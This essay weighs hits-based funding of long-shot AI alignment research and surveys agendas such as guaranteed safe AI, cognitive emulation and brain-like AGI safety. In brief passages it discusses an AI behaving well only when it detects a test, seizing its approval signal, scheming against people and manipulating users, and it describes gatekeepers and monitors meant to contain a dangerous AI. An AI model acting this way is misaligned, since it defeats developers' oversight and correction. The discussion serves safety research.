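# How to value long-shot AI alignment research

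## What hits-based giving is

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Most of the difficulty lies in doing this when the system is more capable than they are. Developers align current systems largely by having people or other AI models rate a system's answers, then training the system to make highly rated answers more likely. This depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

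Some researchers doubt that such methods will work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. A rater who cannot follow a system's work can only reward answers that look right. Also, a system that behaves well only when it detects a test gets the same test score as one that always behaves well. Other researchers expect the standard methods to be enough if developers keep improving them and use AI to help check AI.

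Disagreement about whether the usual methods will work affects where money should go. Someone who expects them to fail will look for something built on different principles, such as mathematical proof that a system stays within safe bounds, a working computer model of a human brain, or a theory of what goals and agents are. Such a programme is a long shot, meaning that it will probably fail but would greatly reduce the risk from AI if it succeeded. The usual argument for funding it comes from hits-based giving, a style of philanthropy in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes.

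### Expected value and heavy tails

The expected value of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, compares two grants of $1 million. The first will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The second has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The second grant's expected value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, the same as the first's, so a donor who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one. But if the true chance of success is 5%, the second grant is worth half as much as the first, and a single failure would not reveal that the 10% estimate was wrong.

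Gambles like this matter most where outcomes are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but large enough to supply much of the total. Adult height is not heavy-tailed, because the tallest person in a room of a hundred hardly moves the average. In an invented portfolio of 100 grants of $1 million each, 90 achieve nothing, nine prevent 500 deaths each, and one prevents 50,000. The typical grant fails completely, but the portfolio prevents 54,500 deaths, or 545 per grant, which is slightly better than Karnofsky's safe option. Without the one hit, the average of the other 99 drops to about 45.

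Start-up investing seems to work this way. In *Black Swan Farming*, Graham (2012) put the total value of the companies his firm Y Combinator had funded at around $10 billion, with Dropbox and Airbnb making up about three quarters of it. Karnofsky only suspects that philanthropy follows the same pattern.

### Karnofsky's essay

Holden Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as the expected value was high enough. He and Cari Tuna had to approve every grant at the time. Part of his argument is that philanthropists have less money than governments or investors, but do not need to make a profit or persuade a wide public. They are therefore better placed to fund early and strange ideas, including ones that need decades to succeed.

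The more unusual part of the essay lists rules that Karnofsky rejects, many of them ordinarily prudent, because they would discourage the biggest successes imaginable. A hits-based funder cannot insist on strong evidence beforehand, because good evidence takes sustained and well-funded effort, and an idea that already has it has probably found other backers. The funder also cannot demand a high probability of success, and it cannot defer to experts, since changing what experts believe may itself be the hit. Karnofsky accepts controversy, and decisions too complicated to defend fully in writing. He even accepts advice from a circle of friends who share the funder's outlook, though he concedes that this greatly raises the risk of losing objectivity. He mentions that he shares a house with like-minded friends.

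He still expects funders to be careful. He thinks it would be a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with the funder. Staff should know a field deeply enough to understand why other funders stayed away, and should weigh the worst plausible result of a grant as well as the best. He also tries to distinguish hits-based funders from arrogant ones by their conduct. A hits-based funder admits uncertainty, works hard to learn the case against its own ideas, and does not deceive or coerce anyone in pursuit of them.

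Karnofsky expects many outsiders to see Open Philanthropy as overconfident and underinformed, and he grants that there is a real risk that they are right. Graham similarly says that the best start-up ideas look bad at first, but that the vast majority of ideas that look bad are bad. Expert scepticism therefore cannot count in favour of a long shot, and at most helps explain why nobody has funded the work yet.

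### Two historical cases

Karnofsky supports the approach with three examples: the Green Revolution, the contraceptive pill and the American conservative legal movement. The first two have reasonably clear records of what funders spent and what happened next.

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding crops, fertiliser and newer farming methods through much of the developing world. The Rockefeller Archive Center traces it to 1941, when the Rockefeller Foundation sent three professors on a two-month drive around Mexico to look for ways to improve crop yields. Philanthropy Roundtable lists the early spending as $20,000 for a survey and $192,800 for a laboratory. By its count, the Rockefeller Foundation spent $600 million over the next half-century, and Ford and other foundations added hundreds of millions more.

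Mexico became self-sufficient in corn by 1948 and in wheat by 1956. *Two blades of grass* (Gollin, Worm Hansen and Wingender) estimates that the new varieties raised yields across the developing world by 44% between 1965 and 2010. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* describes a study of more than 600,000 children whose results imply 3 to 6 million fewer infant deaths a year by 2000. Karnofsky quotes the more famous claim, from Wikipedia, that the Green Revolution saved a billion people from starvation, but that claim is much shakier. African Arguments' *New research further debunks legend of the Green Revolution* covers the challenge to the Indian part of that story.

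A funder can take credit only for the difference it made, and someone else might have bred these crops later. Gollin and colleagues estimate that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, GDP per head in the developing world would have been 17% lower in 2010, with a cumulative loss of $83 trillion over 45 years. Governments, farmers and other scientists deserve most of the credit for avoiding that loss, but a thousandth of it is still $83 billion, many times what the foundations paid.

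So the hit still looks large on fairly sceptical assumptions. It is less clear that the project was ever a long shot, with a 90% chance of failure. The Mexican programme raised corn yields straight away simply by giving farmers the best Mexican varieties from other regions, and its staff could measure their progress at every harvest.

The pill is a closer match. Jonathan Eig, who wrote a history of it, told National Geographic (2014) that no drug company, university or government agency was going to fund the project. Katharine McCormick, an heiress with a science degree from MIT, began funding the biologist Gregory Pincus in 1953. Her first cheque was for $40,000 according to Philanthropy Roundtable and $20,000 according to HistoryNet. Both put her total at about $2 million, which Philanthropy Roundtable equates to roughly $20 million today. According to PBS, the pill was on the market by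 1960. If McCormick was as indispensable as these accounts suggest, her $2 million produced a very large return within seven years.

But she wanted a product rather than basic science, so she turned down suggestions that she spread her money over many laboratories. She moved across the country to watch the work and kept pressing for faster trials. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the researchers tested drugs on women without their knowledge or consent, and Pincus announced success after trials on only about 60 women, none for longer than a year. Ms. Magazine's *The Forgotten Mother of the Contraceptive Pill* (2025) calls the early human trials inhumane and exploitative. Karnofsky says he chose his examples for the size of their impact, not for whether it was good. That is reasonable, but it is hard to see how this project could have met his own rule against deception and coercion.

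The obvious worry about all such stories is survivorship bias, because people write histories of the pill and forget the donors whose chemists found nothing. Karnofsky raises this in a footnote and replies that the pool was small, since each of these donors would probably have appeared on a short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. That helps somewhat, but even a few donors may have funded many failed projects, and the cases alone don't show the ratio of misses to hits.

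### The current version

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, a shorter restatement of the 2016 essay, keeps the example of the two $1 million grants and most of the reasoning. It adds that the organisation now sees a practical reason to favour a lower-risk grant even when a riskier one looks better on paper, because it suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and because failed bets have real costs.

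Coefficient Giving is also firmer about goals. Karnofsky had stressed backing strong people with few conditions. Coefficient Giving still looks for strong people, but it tries to fund only those with clear goals and outputs that others can read, and it declines a project if staff cannot say what success would look like. Its grant investigators forecast a grant's odds of success and track how the forecasts turn out. A protein-design lab can meet that standard fairly easily, but it is demanding for a programme whose researchers are still trying to work out what an agent is.

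The organisation also lists its own results. One hit is David Baker's protein-design laboratory, which it began funding in 2017. Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. The disappointments include gene-drive research against malaria, which has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives, and advocacy for pandemic preparedness, where governments never provided most of the proposed funding.

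AI safety was one of Coefficient Giving's early bets, and its first grants in the area "felt highly speculative", according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). One of them, $250,000 in 2019, went to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. MATS has grown from a first cohort of five fellows to multiple cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. These figures measure people entering the field and are weak evidence of whether AI is any safer. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The letter attributes the increase to empirical safety work having become more tractable as AI improved, and describes a diversified approach with no single theory of how to make AI go well, so the increase should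 not be read as a surge of money into long shots.

### What a hits-based funder gives up

People usually contrast hits-based giving with the approach of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends programmes with strong evidence behind them. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a proposal for counting the successes of hits-based funders, describes GiveWell as backing organisations whose expected value is relatively well known, even if any one of them may turn out to have no effect. A funder can do both kinds of giving. Coefficient Giving, for example, recently committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations.

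The first thing a hits-based funder gives up is any independent measurement of the work it funds. A malaria charity can point to trials of the same intervention elsewhere, while a new research programme has only arguments and the judgement of people who find them convincing. Without measurements, outsiders lose much of their ability to check the funder's decisions. Karnofsky says that his organisation's write-ups, unlike GiveWell's, will not always give a stranger enough reason to trust the decision.

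Hits-based giving also makes it harder for funders to learn from their results. Suppose, using invented odds, that a funder with good judgement picks projects that each have a 10% chance of success, and a funder with poor judgement picks projects that each have a 1% chance. After ten independent grants, the good funder would have seen only failures about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times), and the poor funder about 90% of the time. Ten failures in a row are only about 2.6 times as likely under poor judgement as under good. By contrast, an evidence-based funder whose programme failed ten times in a row would know that something was wrong.

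### Where the venture comparison breaks down

Venture funds face many of the same handicaps. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, describe a start-up's odds of success as low, extremely skewed and unknowable until someone invests. But after investing, a fund learns how well it chose from how much money it gets back. They give the example of Sequoia Capital, which invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999 and had sold its stake by 2005. Gains like that pay for the failures, and a fund that keeps choosing badly eventually runs out of investors.

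Graham complains about having to wait even two years to recognise a big winner. The only thing he can measure early is how many of his start-ups raise money from other investors, and he considers that number worse than useless, because a batch that everybody wants to fund is probably too safe.

A funder of alignment research may never learn whether a grant worked. Even if a programme succeeds, a company builds its AI on the results, and no catastrophe follows, the funder still doesn't know whether there would have been a catastrophe without the programme. If a catastrophe does happen, it may be too late for anyone to use the lesson. Some grants could even make matters worse, and the funder's accounts would never show the harm. In the meantime, the funder can count papers, new recruits and the interest of other donors, but these measures are uncomfortably similar to the fundraising figure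 that Graham has learned to distrust.

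## The main long-shot alignment agendas

A funder may never learn whether a long-shot grant worked, so they have to judge the plan by what the researchers would deliver if all went well and what must be true for them to succeed. Long shots in alignment vary widely in both. Guaranteed safe AI and cognitive emulation are plans for building AI that people can check. Brain-like AGI safety and whole brain emulation start from the human brain, while theory-heavy work starts from mathematics and philosophy.

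### Guaranteed safe AI

Developers currently test AI systems by looking for inputs that make them misbehave, which can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) compares this with bridge-building before engineers had good theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% of bridges now fail per decade. The paper calls for a similar change in AI. Above some level of risk, developers would have to give a numerical bound on the chance of harm, which outsiders could check.

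The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in the world model's terms. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right.

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, suggests electricity grids as a suitable use for the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Engineers would first model the grid's lines and power stations, then specify the maximum load for each line. A powerful AI would propose a plan for running the grid, along with a proof that the plan respects those limits. A small program, which another co-author, Steve Omohundro, calls a gatekeeper, would check the proof and block the plan if the proof failed. Checking a proof takes little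 computation, even when finding it is very hard, so nobody would have to understand or trust the AI. Once the plan was running, a monitor would compare the grid's behaviour with the model's predictions and switch to a cautious backup controller if the two no longer matched.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models range from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 the developer has no world model. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, level 3 is a causal model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model with a formal proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. At level 5 the developer needs no world model, because the specification covers every possible world. Specifications range from level 0 to level 7. Level 1 is human judges' intuitions, level 3 is hand-written rules for a few tractable properties,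 and level 7 is a complete statement of everything people might want in every context.

Verifiers are graded from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated searches for bad inputs are levels 4 and 5. At levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and at level 8 the developer also knows at any moment how much of the search remains. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read. According to the paper, strong guarantees need level 8 or higher. Developers can use different grades within one system, for instance by modelling its sensors very strictly and the people around it more loosely.

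Every such guarantee depends on the world model, and the paper gives a formula for how the model's errors build up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the AI meets its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For example, if ε were one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability would be about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Guaranteeing 99% over 1,000 steps would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. So even a flawless proof can give a weak guarantee when it covers many steps. Ammann suggests approving the AI only for short periods, after which it would shut down or switch to a safe mode unless it passed verification again.

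### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann answers at length, objects that nobody has produced a proof of this kind for any physical system. Engineers proved only that the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain bugs, and a defective transistor could still have ruined the landing. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they won't crash, despite the great deal of money invested in them. Such proofs would be valuable with or without advanced AI, so Dickson takes their absence as a sign that they are not remotely practical.

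Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model and not the world itself, but she replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 leaves out almost everything about the temperature, but if that limit is correct, a proof can safely rely on it. Engineers can build such models by allowing for more possibilities than the real system has, which Ammann calls sound overapproximation. The drawback is that the AI must avoid some actions that would have been harmless.

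The clearest example is DNA synthesis machines, which a malicious person or an AI might use to make a dangerous virus. Dickson thinks that predicting how a new virus would affect people requires a physical simulation of an entire human body over several years. He notes that in 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this type covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. Ammann proposes modeling only whether any protein the virus makes could help it enter a human cell. She accepts that this is currently too hard and would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Omohundro wants something simpler still, a machine that can make only the sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. That looks much more feasible, but mainly because the board would already have decided which sequences are safe, so the proof would only have to cover the machine.

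Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a related complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification, but thinks guaranteed safe AI only moves the difficulty, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Ammann answers that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit, so people can inspect and correct them. This is a real advantage over leaving the assumptions implicit in training data, though an assumption that is easy to inspect may still be wrong.

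Hatfield-Dodds also argues that verification tools cannot handle the billions of parameters in even a small language model. Ammann largely agrees, but her plan doesn't require verifying those parameters, because its guarantee does not concern the AI's internal workings.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda vaporware and asked for a demonstration. He complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about AI in general when they argue that it is important. He also thought that a monitor would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This last objection seems unfair, since the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor is there to check that.

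The complaint about scope is harder to answer. Ammann excludes chatbots, because conversation is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally, and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She wants to contain an AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly while still getting useful work from it. To stop the AI from manipulating people through its answers, she would require a proof that each answer is the only correct one, so that the AI could choose only between giving it and staying silent. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet that condition, and it may well be small.

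Full success would let people use such an AI across many important industries, with a bound on harm that rival companies and governments could check independently. A smaller success would be critical software without exploitable bugs. One precedent is seL4, an operating system core that researchers have formally verified in full. The verification took a lot of expert labour, but AI is reducing the work that proofs require. Ammann reported in early 2025 that success rates on one theorem-proving benchmark had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

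Dickson expected this, and replied that the greatest difficulties come earlier, when people write the models and specifications. That still seems right in 2026, so the world model is the most worrying assumption. The British research agency ARIA backed the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which it has since redirected.

### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022 by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, also wanted AI that people could check, but it hoped to achieve this by making the AI's reasoning readable. In February 2023 it proposed "cognitive emulation", meaning systems that solve problems the way people do, by copying their reasoning steps but not the neurons behind them. A cognitive emulation would play chess well for the same reasons a human player does.

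Conjecture aimed to build what it called predictably boundable systems. Developers of a large language model often discover what it can do only after training it, and sometimes long after releasing it. With a boundable system, they would know its limits in advance and could keep it within the range of human ability. Conjecture argued that people have long experience managing human-level abilities through laws and institutions, and that this experience would carry over to machines with the same limits. It did not claim that such a system would have good values.

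Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes how the company meant to build a cognitive emulation system. Developers would take a task that people know how to do and break the reasoning into explicit steps. For each step they would write ordinary software or train a small, specialised model, and they would use language models sparingly. The finished workflow would be in language that users could read and edit. Developers would keep it in a library and combine it with others to handle harder tasks, with a person supervising throughout. The plan ruled out autonomous agents and uncapped scaling.

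If Conjecture's approach worked, the main danger would shift from AI that pursues the wrong goals to people who misuse AI, which is at least a more familiar problem. The larger benefit would come later, because Conjecture hoped to use the resulting systems to speed up the research needed to align superintelligence.

Conjecture's agenda depends on whether a system built from readable parts can be both capable and readable as a whole. Human reasoning may not divide neatly into such parts. A decent chess player calculates a few moves ahead, but much of the skill is a feeling for good positions that the player cannot put into words. Conjecture accepted that human intuition is partly opaque and that a working system would need some components nobody understood. It proposed to use as few of these as possible and to keep track of where they were.

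Conjecture's own example from computer chess points to another problem. Deep Blue needed a lot of specialised human design, whereas AlphaZero taught itself the game, was simpler in some ways, and played far better. If general intelligence works the same way, readable systems will fall behind. Even if each part of a system stays within human limits, a thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed would together exceed them, and no supervisor could follow what they were doing.

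Outsiders had little chance to test these worries because Conjecture withheld most of the technical details, saying that other companies were racing to build more powerful AI. By the end of 2024 it had changed its vocabulary. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), also published as *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, sets out the company's plans for 2025 and beyond. It treats safe AI largely as a question of how to build "cognitive software" well. The plan is still recognisably to assemble AI from components, but the roadmap presents it more as software engineering than as a way to copy human thought.

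Conjecture may no longer be pursuing the original agenda. The undated *Our Story* page on its website still calls cognitive emulation its roadmap, but the newest article listed there is from December 2024. Leahy stopped being chief executive in 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

### Brain-like AGI safety

Steven Byrnes, a researcher funded by the Astera Institute since 2022, is preparing for a type of AI that does not exist yet. He believes that human intelligence comes mostly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks this algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. Nobody knows how it works, but he expects that someone will eventually figure it out or invent something similar, leading to AGI and then superintelligence.

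Byrnes classes such an AI as a reinforcement learning system, which learns to act in whatever way earns it the most reward. It would build a model of the world, use it to predict where different plans lead, and choose plans that it expects to score well on a reward function. Programmers write this function, which plays roughly the role that hunger, pain and affection play in people.

Today's programmers try an obvious reward function, watch what happens, and change it if the AI misbehaves. Byrnes expects this to work, and even to be profitable, as long as the AI is too weak to resist. Once the AI can resist, a mistake could be impossible to correct. For example, an AI that gets reward when people approve of it might do best by seizing control of the approval signal, a possibility that Dalrymple and colleagues also raise. Byrnes thinks that without new techniques a brain-like AGI would probably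 scheme against people. He hopes that its developers will notice the danger in time and find a better reward function in the literature.

He has had two broad ideas for a solution since at least 2022. One is to plant good desires in the AI at some point during its development and hope that it keeps them as it learns. The other is to reverse-engineer the instincts behind human kindness and respect for norms, and write something similar into the reward function. His evidence that such instincts can work in principle is that some people turn out wise and kind.

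Byrnes spent 2025 trying to turn these ideas into a real plan, and concluded that both have severe problems that may or may not be solvable. An AI with planted desires would keep learning and encounter options its designers never imagined. If its concept of flourishing changed, its desire for people to flourish could come to mean something quite different. Human instincts have a better record, but only in creatures that think at human speed and live among others of roughly equal power. Byrnes worries that these instincts would not restrain an AI without those limits, and that nobody could keep the limits in place for as long as the AI ran. He now sees the two ideas as points on a single spectrum and dislikes all of it, but he has nothing better to offer.

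In 2026, he aims to make progress towards a solution, or towards a proof that there isn't one. A solution would include draft code for reward functions and training environments, and a way to test parts of the plan in advance. The work is slow partly because researchers have so little to experiment on. Neuroscientists can check a theory of social instincts against a large body of existing evidence, but nobody can yet run a brain-like AGI to see what motivations it has.

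The agenda also depends on Byrnes's guess that language models will level off before they reach AGI as he defines it, leaving room for a different kind of AI. He acknowledged in late 2025 that they had not leveled off, and they have kept improving since. If they reach AGI first, much of his work will be about the wrong kind of AI. As a fallback, he argues that nobody knows which design will lead to AGI, so the field should prepare for several, and that brain-like AI gets far less attention than language models. That is a good reason for a few people to work on it even if his forecast is probably wrong.

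### Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would run a detailed computer model of a particular person's brain, so nobody would have to design a mind. If the model were faithful and the person trustworthy, people would have an AI whose character they already knew. It might work on alignment for a long time, or do some of the jobs that society would otherwise give to less familiar machines.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original brain, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would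 recall the event or report having no memory of it. The difference matters for safety because people would rely on an emulation most in situations that the original person had never faced.

Researchers first record the activity of a living brain, and ideally switch selected neurons on and off to see how others respond. After the subject dies, they preserve the brain chemically and cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each slice under an electron microscope, and software traces the neurons from one slice to the next while people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Programmers then build a model with the same connections and adjust it until it reproduces the recorded activity. Finally, they test the model on recordings they held back, and connect it to a simulated body or a robot to see whether it behaves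 like the original.

A connectome is not enough on its own, because it leaves out most of what determines how a neuron responds. A signal from one neuron may make the next more or less likely to fire, depending on the chemical the first releases and the receptors on the second. Electron microscopy captures very little of this chemistry. Suppose a map shows ten connections but not whether each one excites or inhibits. Then 1,024 different circuits fit the map, even ignoring how strong the connections are. Brains also change their connections as they learn, and hormones and other chemicals alter the behaviour of many neurons at once.

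Recordings of brain activity would narrow down the possibilities, but they are harder to obtain than maps. They have to capture a living brain in real time, whereas researchers can slice and photograph dead tissue slowly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution, and physical limits may prevent this in mammals for the foreseeable future. Even a good recording may fit several models unless researchers also interfere with the neurons and observe the effects.

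The proposed way around this is to study worms, flies and young zebrafish, in which researchers can measure both structure and activity. They would learn rules for predicting how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, then apply those rules to larger brains that they can only map. The plan relies on the rules carrying over from small animals to people, and on researchers choosing the right level of detail. Nobody knows whether that level must include features such as glial cells, which support neurons, or individual proteins.

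An emulation has to be especially accurate to be useful for alignment. It could talk and remember convincingly but still have slightly wrong responses to fear or sympathy, and that error might be dangerous and hard to spot. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard tests of whether an emulation is faithful, even for simple animals.

As of the 2025 report, brain emulation had made meaningful progress only on small organisms. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail was about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more funding might make a noticeable difference, but most of what is missing has to come from laboratory work.

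### Agent foundations and heuristic arguments

Researchers in agent foundations study what agents, goals and reasoning are. They think it is hard to guarantee that an AI will keep its goal as it grows more capable without a precise account of what it means for a machine to have a goal. Success would be a theory exact enough to show which designs stay safe as they grow more capable, and perhaps why most do not.

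One concrete result concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that reasoners know every logical consequence of their beliefs, so they should never be unsure of, say, a distant digit of pi. Real reasoners, including computers, often are unsure of such things. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, described the logical inductor, an algorithm that gives sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them.

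"Logical Induction," by Garrabrant and colleagues, treats each probability as a price in a betting market. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that a computer program can meet this condition, and that many other good properties follow from the condition. The program is far too slow for practical use, but the result clarifies what it means for probabilities to be reasonable.

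Infra-Bayesianism, a theory associated with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, has come closer to engineering. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a range of probabilities and choose the action with the best worst case. For example, an AI running a dam might know only that the chance of a flood is between 10% and 40%. Opening the gates loses 20 units whatever happens, while leaving them shut loses 100 if there is a flood and nothing otherwise. The expected loss from leaving them shut could be as high as 40, so the AI opens them. With a single estimate of 15%, that expected loss would be 15, and the AI would leave them shut. Ammann proposes using such ranges in the world models of guaranteed safe AI, and says that ARIA's programme was paying researchers to develop a modelling language that includes them.

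The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, works on the narrower problem of estimating the chance that an AI will do something disastrous but very rare. Suppose a model causes a disaster only when two features inside it are active together, and each is active on one input in 10,000. If the features are independent, the disaster happens once in 100 million inputs, and a million random tests would miss it about 99% of the time. A formal proof could answer the question, but proofs about large networks are usually infeasible.

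A heuristic argument is meant to fill this gap. The researcher starts by assuming that the features are independent, then revises the estimate whenever the network's structure gives a reason to. If half the inputs that activate one feature also activate the other, the estimate rises to one in 20,000. Researchers hope to automate this reasoning for an entire network, and to detect when a model is behaving well for an unusual reason, such as recognising that it is in a test.

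In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tried several ways of estimating the probability of very rare outputs from small language models. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity did better than plain random testing, but importance sampling, a more conventional technique, worked best. It concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause the output, then corrects the estimate for that bias. The experiment showed that researchers can measure progress on the problem, but not that the centre's theoretical approach is the best way to solve it.

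Both lines of work assume that fairly simple principles exist and apply to the networks developers train. Agent foundations can succeed only if a general theory of agents also describes systems nobody designed by hand. Heuristic arguments work only if the behaviour of a huge network has explanations short enough for a computer to find. Neither assumption is absurd, but a trained network could turn out to be a mass of special cases, and researchers might then spend years on elegant mathematics that does not apply to it.

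### The agendas compared

| Agenda | What a hit would be | Key assumption | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | Useful work from dangerous AI, with a bound on harm that outsiders can check | People can write good enough world models and specifications where it matters | Proofs, and especially the models and specifications behind them |
| Cognitive emulation | Human-level AI with known limits and readable reasoning | Readable parts can add up to a capable and readable whole | Concepts: how to break human reasoning into steps |
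| Brain-like AGI safety | A reward function that gives brain-like AGI good motives | Language models level off and brain-like AI overtakes them | Concepts: how rewards shape lasting desires |
| Whole brain emulation | A faithful working model of a trustworthy person's brain | Researchers can infer how neurons behave from their structure | Laboratory data |
| Theory-heavy work | A theory of which designs keep their goals, or reliable estimates of rare disasters | Simple principles exist and apply to trained networks | Concepts, followed by proofs |

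## The expected-value argument for funding long shots

Each of these agendas depends on an assumption that may well be false. The argument for funding one anyway has five premises:

1. If the agenda succeeded, it would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI.
2. Its chance of success is low but not negligible.
3. More money or people would raise that chance.
4. Few others are working on it.
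5. No other use of the same money or people would do more.

A funder who accepts all five premises, and wants to reduce the risk as much as possible, should pay for the work. The premises resemble Coefficient Giving's general criteria for grants, which are whether a problem is important, whether other funders neglect the approach, and whether there is a clear path to success.

### Objections to the premises

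The first premise assumes there is a large risk to remove. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, the forecaster NunoSempere (2026) guesses that the chance of human extinction from all causes over roughly the next century is between 7% and 30%. If the true figure is near 7%, no alignment agenda could lower the risk by ten percentage points. An agenda also gets credit only for removing risk that other methods would have left in place. If developers were going to align their systems by ordinary means anyway, a mathematical guarantee would add little.

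One argument for funding long shots is that they insure against the failure of ordinary methods. AE Studio, a technology company that pays for its own alignment research, reports that fewer than one in ten of the top alignment researchers it surveyed expected today's methods to solve the core problem before AGI. AE Studio specialises in neglected approaches, so it has a stake in that result, and the survey doesn't show that unusual methods would do any better. But the result makes it hard to assume there is no risk that today's methods will fail.

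The second premise is easy to assert. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) criticises people who defend a bold claim about the far future by giving it a probability of, say, 1% and adding that this is enough when the stakes are so high. Anyone can invent high-stakes claims. Thorstad's example is a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most such claims contradict one another, so most must be very improbable, and anyone who gives theirs 1% has to argue for that figure.

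Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, replied that reasonable people disagree about which claims are initially implausible, and that Thorstad cannot treat his own starting point as the default. Chappell also thinks that refusing to give a number amounts in practice to giving zero. Thorstad and Chappell both have a point, but there is more to examine in an alignment agenda than in a claim about the far future. The verification of seL4 is a reason to give the narrower versions of guaranteed safe AI a real chance of success, and Byrnes's doubts about both of his own ideas are a reason to give brain-like AGI safety a lower one. The premise needs a chance of perhaps a few per cent, which is above the tiny probabilities at which expected value itself becomes a doubtful guide.

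Money does not always buy progress, so the third premise can fail even when the second is true. A field may be short of ideas or experienced people, and a rush of funding may attract projects that are alignment research only in name. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offers a way to estimate what extra money buys when nobody knows how hard a problem is. In his model, researchers solve a problem completely once they have spent some fixed amount, and not at all before. If they cannot guess that amount even to the nearest power of ten, he suggests spreading the probability evenly over the powers of ten between x, the least that a solution could plausibly cost, and y, the most. The chance of success by the time they have spent z is then

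log(z/x) / log(y/x)

so each doubling of total spending adds the same chance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving a problem will cost somewhere between $10 million and $100 billion. Another $100 million has a 10% chance of solving the problem if researchers have already spent $100 million without success, but only a 2% chance if they have already spent $1 billion. Both figures assume that the problem can be solved, so a funder who thinks the chance of that is 50% should halve them.

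Neglect also matters in the model because the same grant buys much more in a small field than in a large one. But the fourth premise may be getting out of date. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) says the organisation expects to move about $1 billion in AI grants this year, and that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions over the next several years. It argues that the field is now short of people who can find and vet projects, rather than money. One commenter disagreed, naming five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million well. A grantmaker replied that a group may use money well and still fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or be waiting for staff to have time to look at it.

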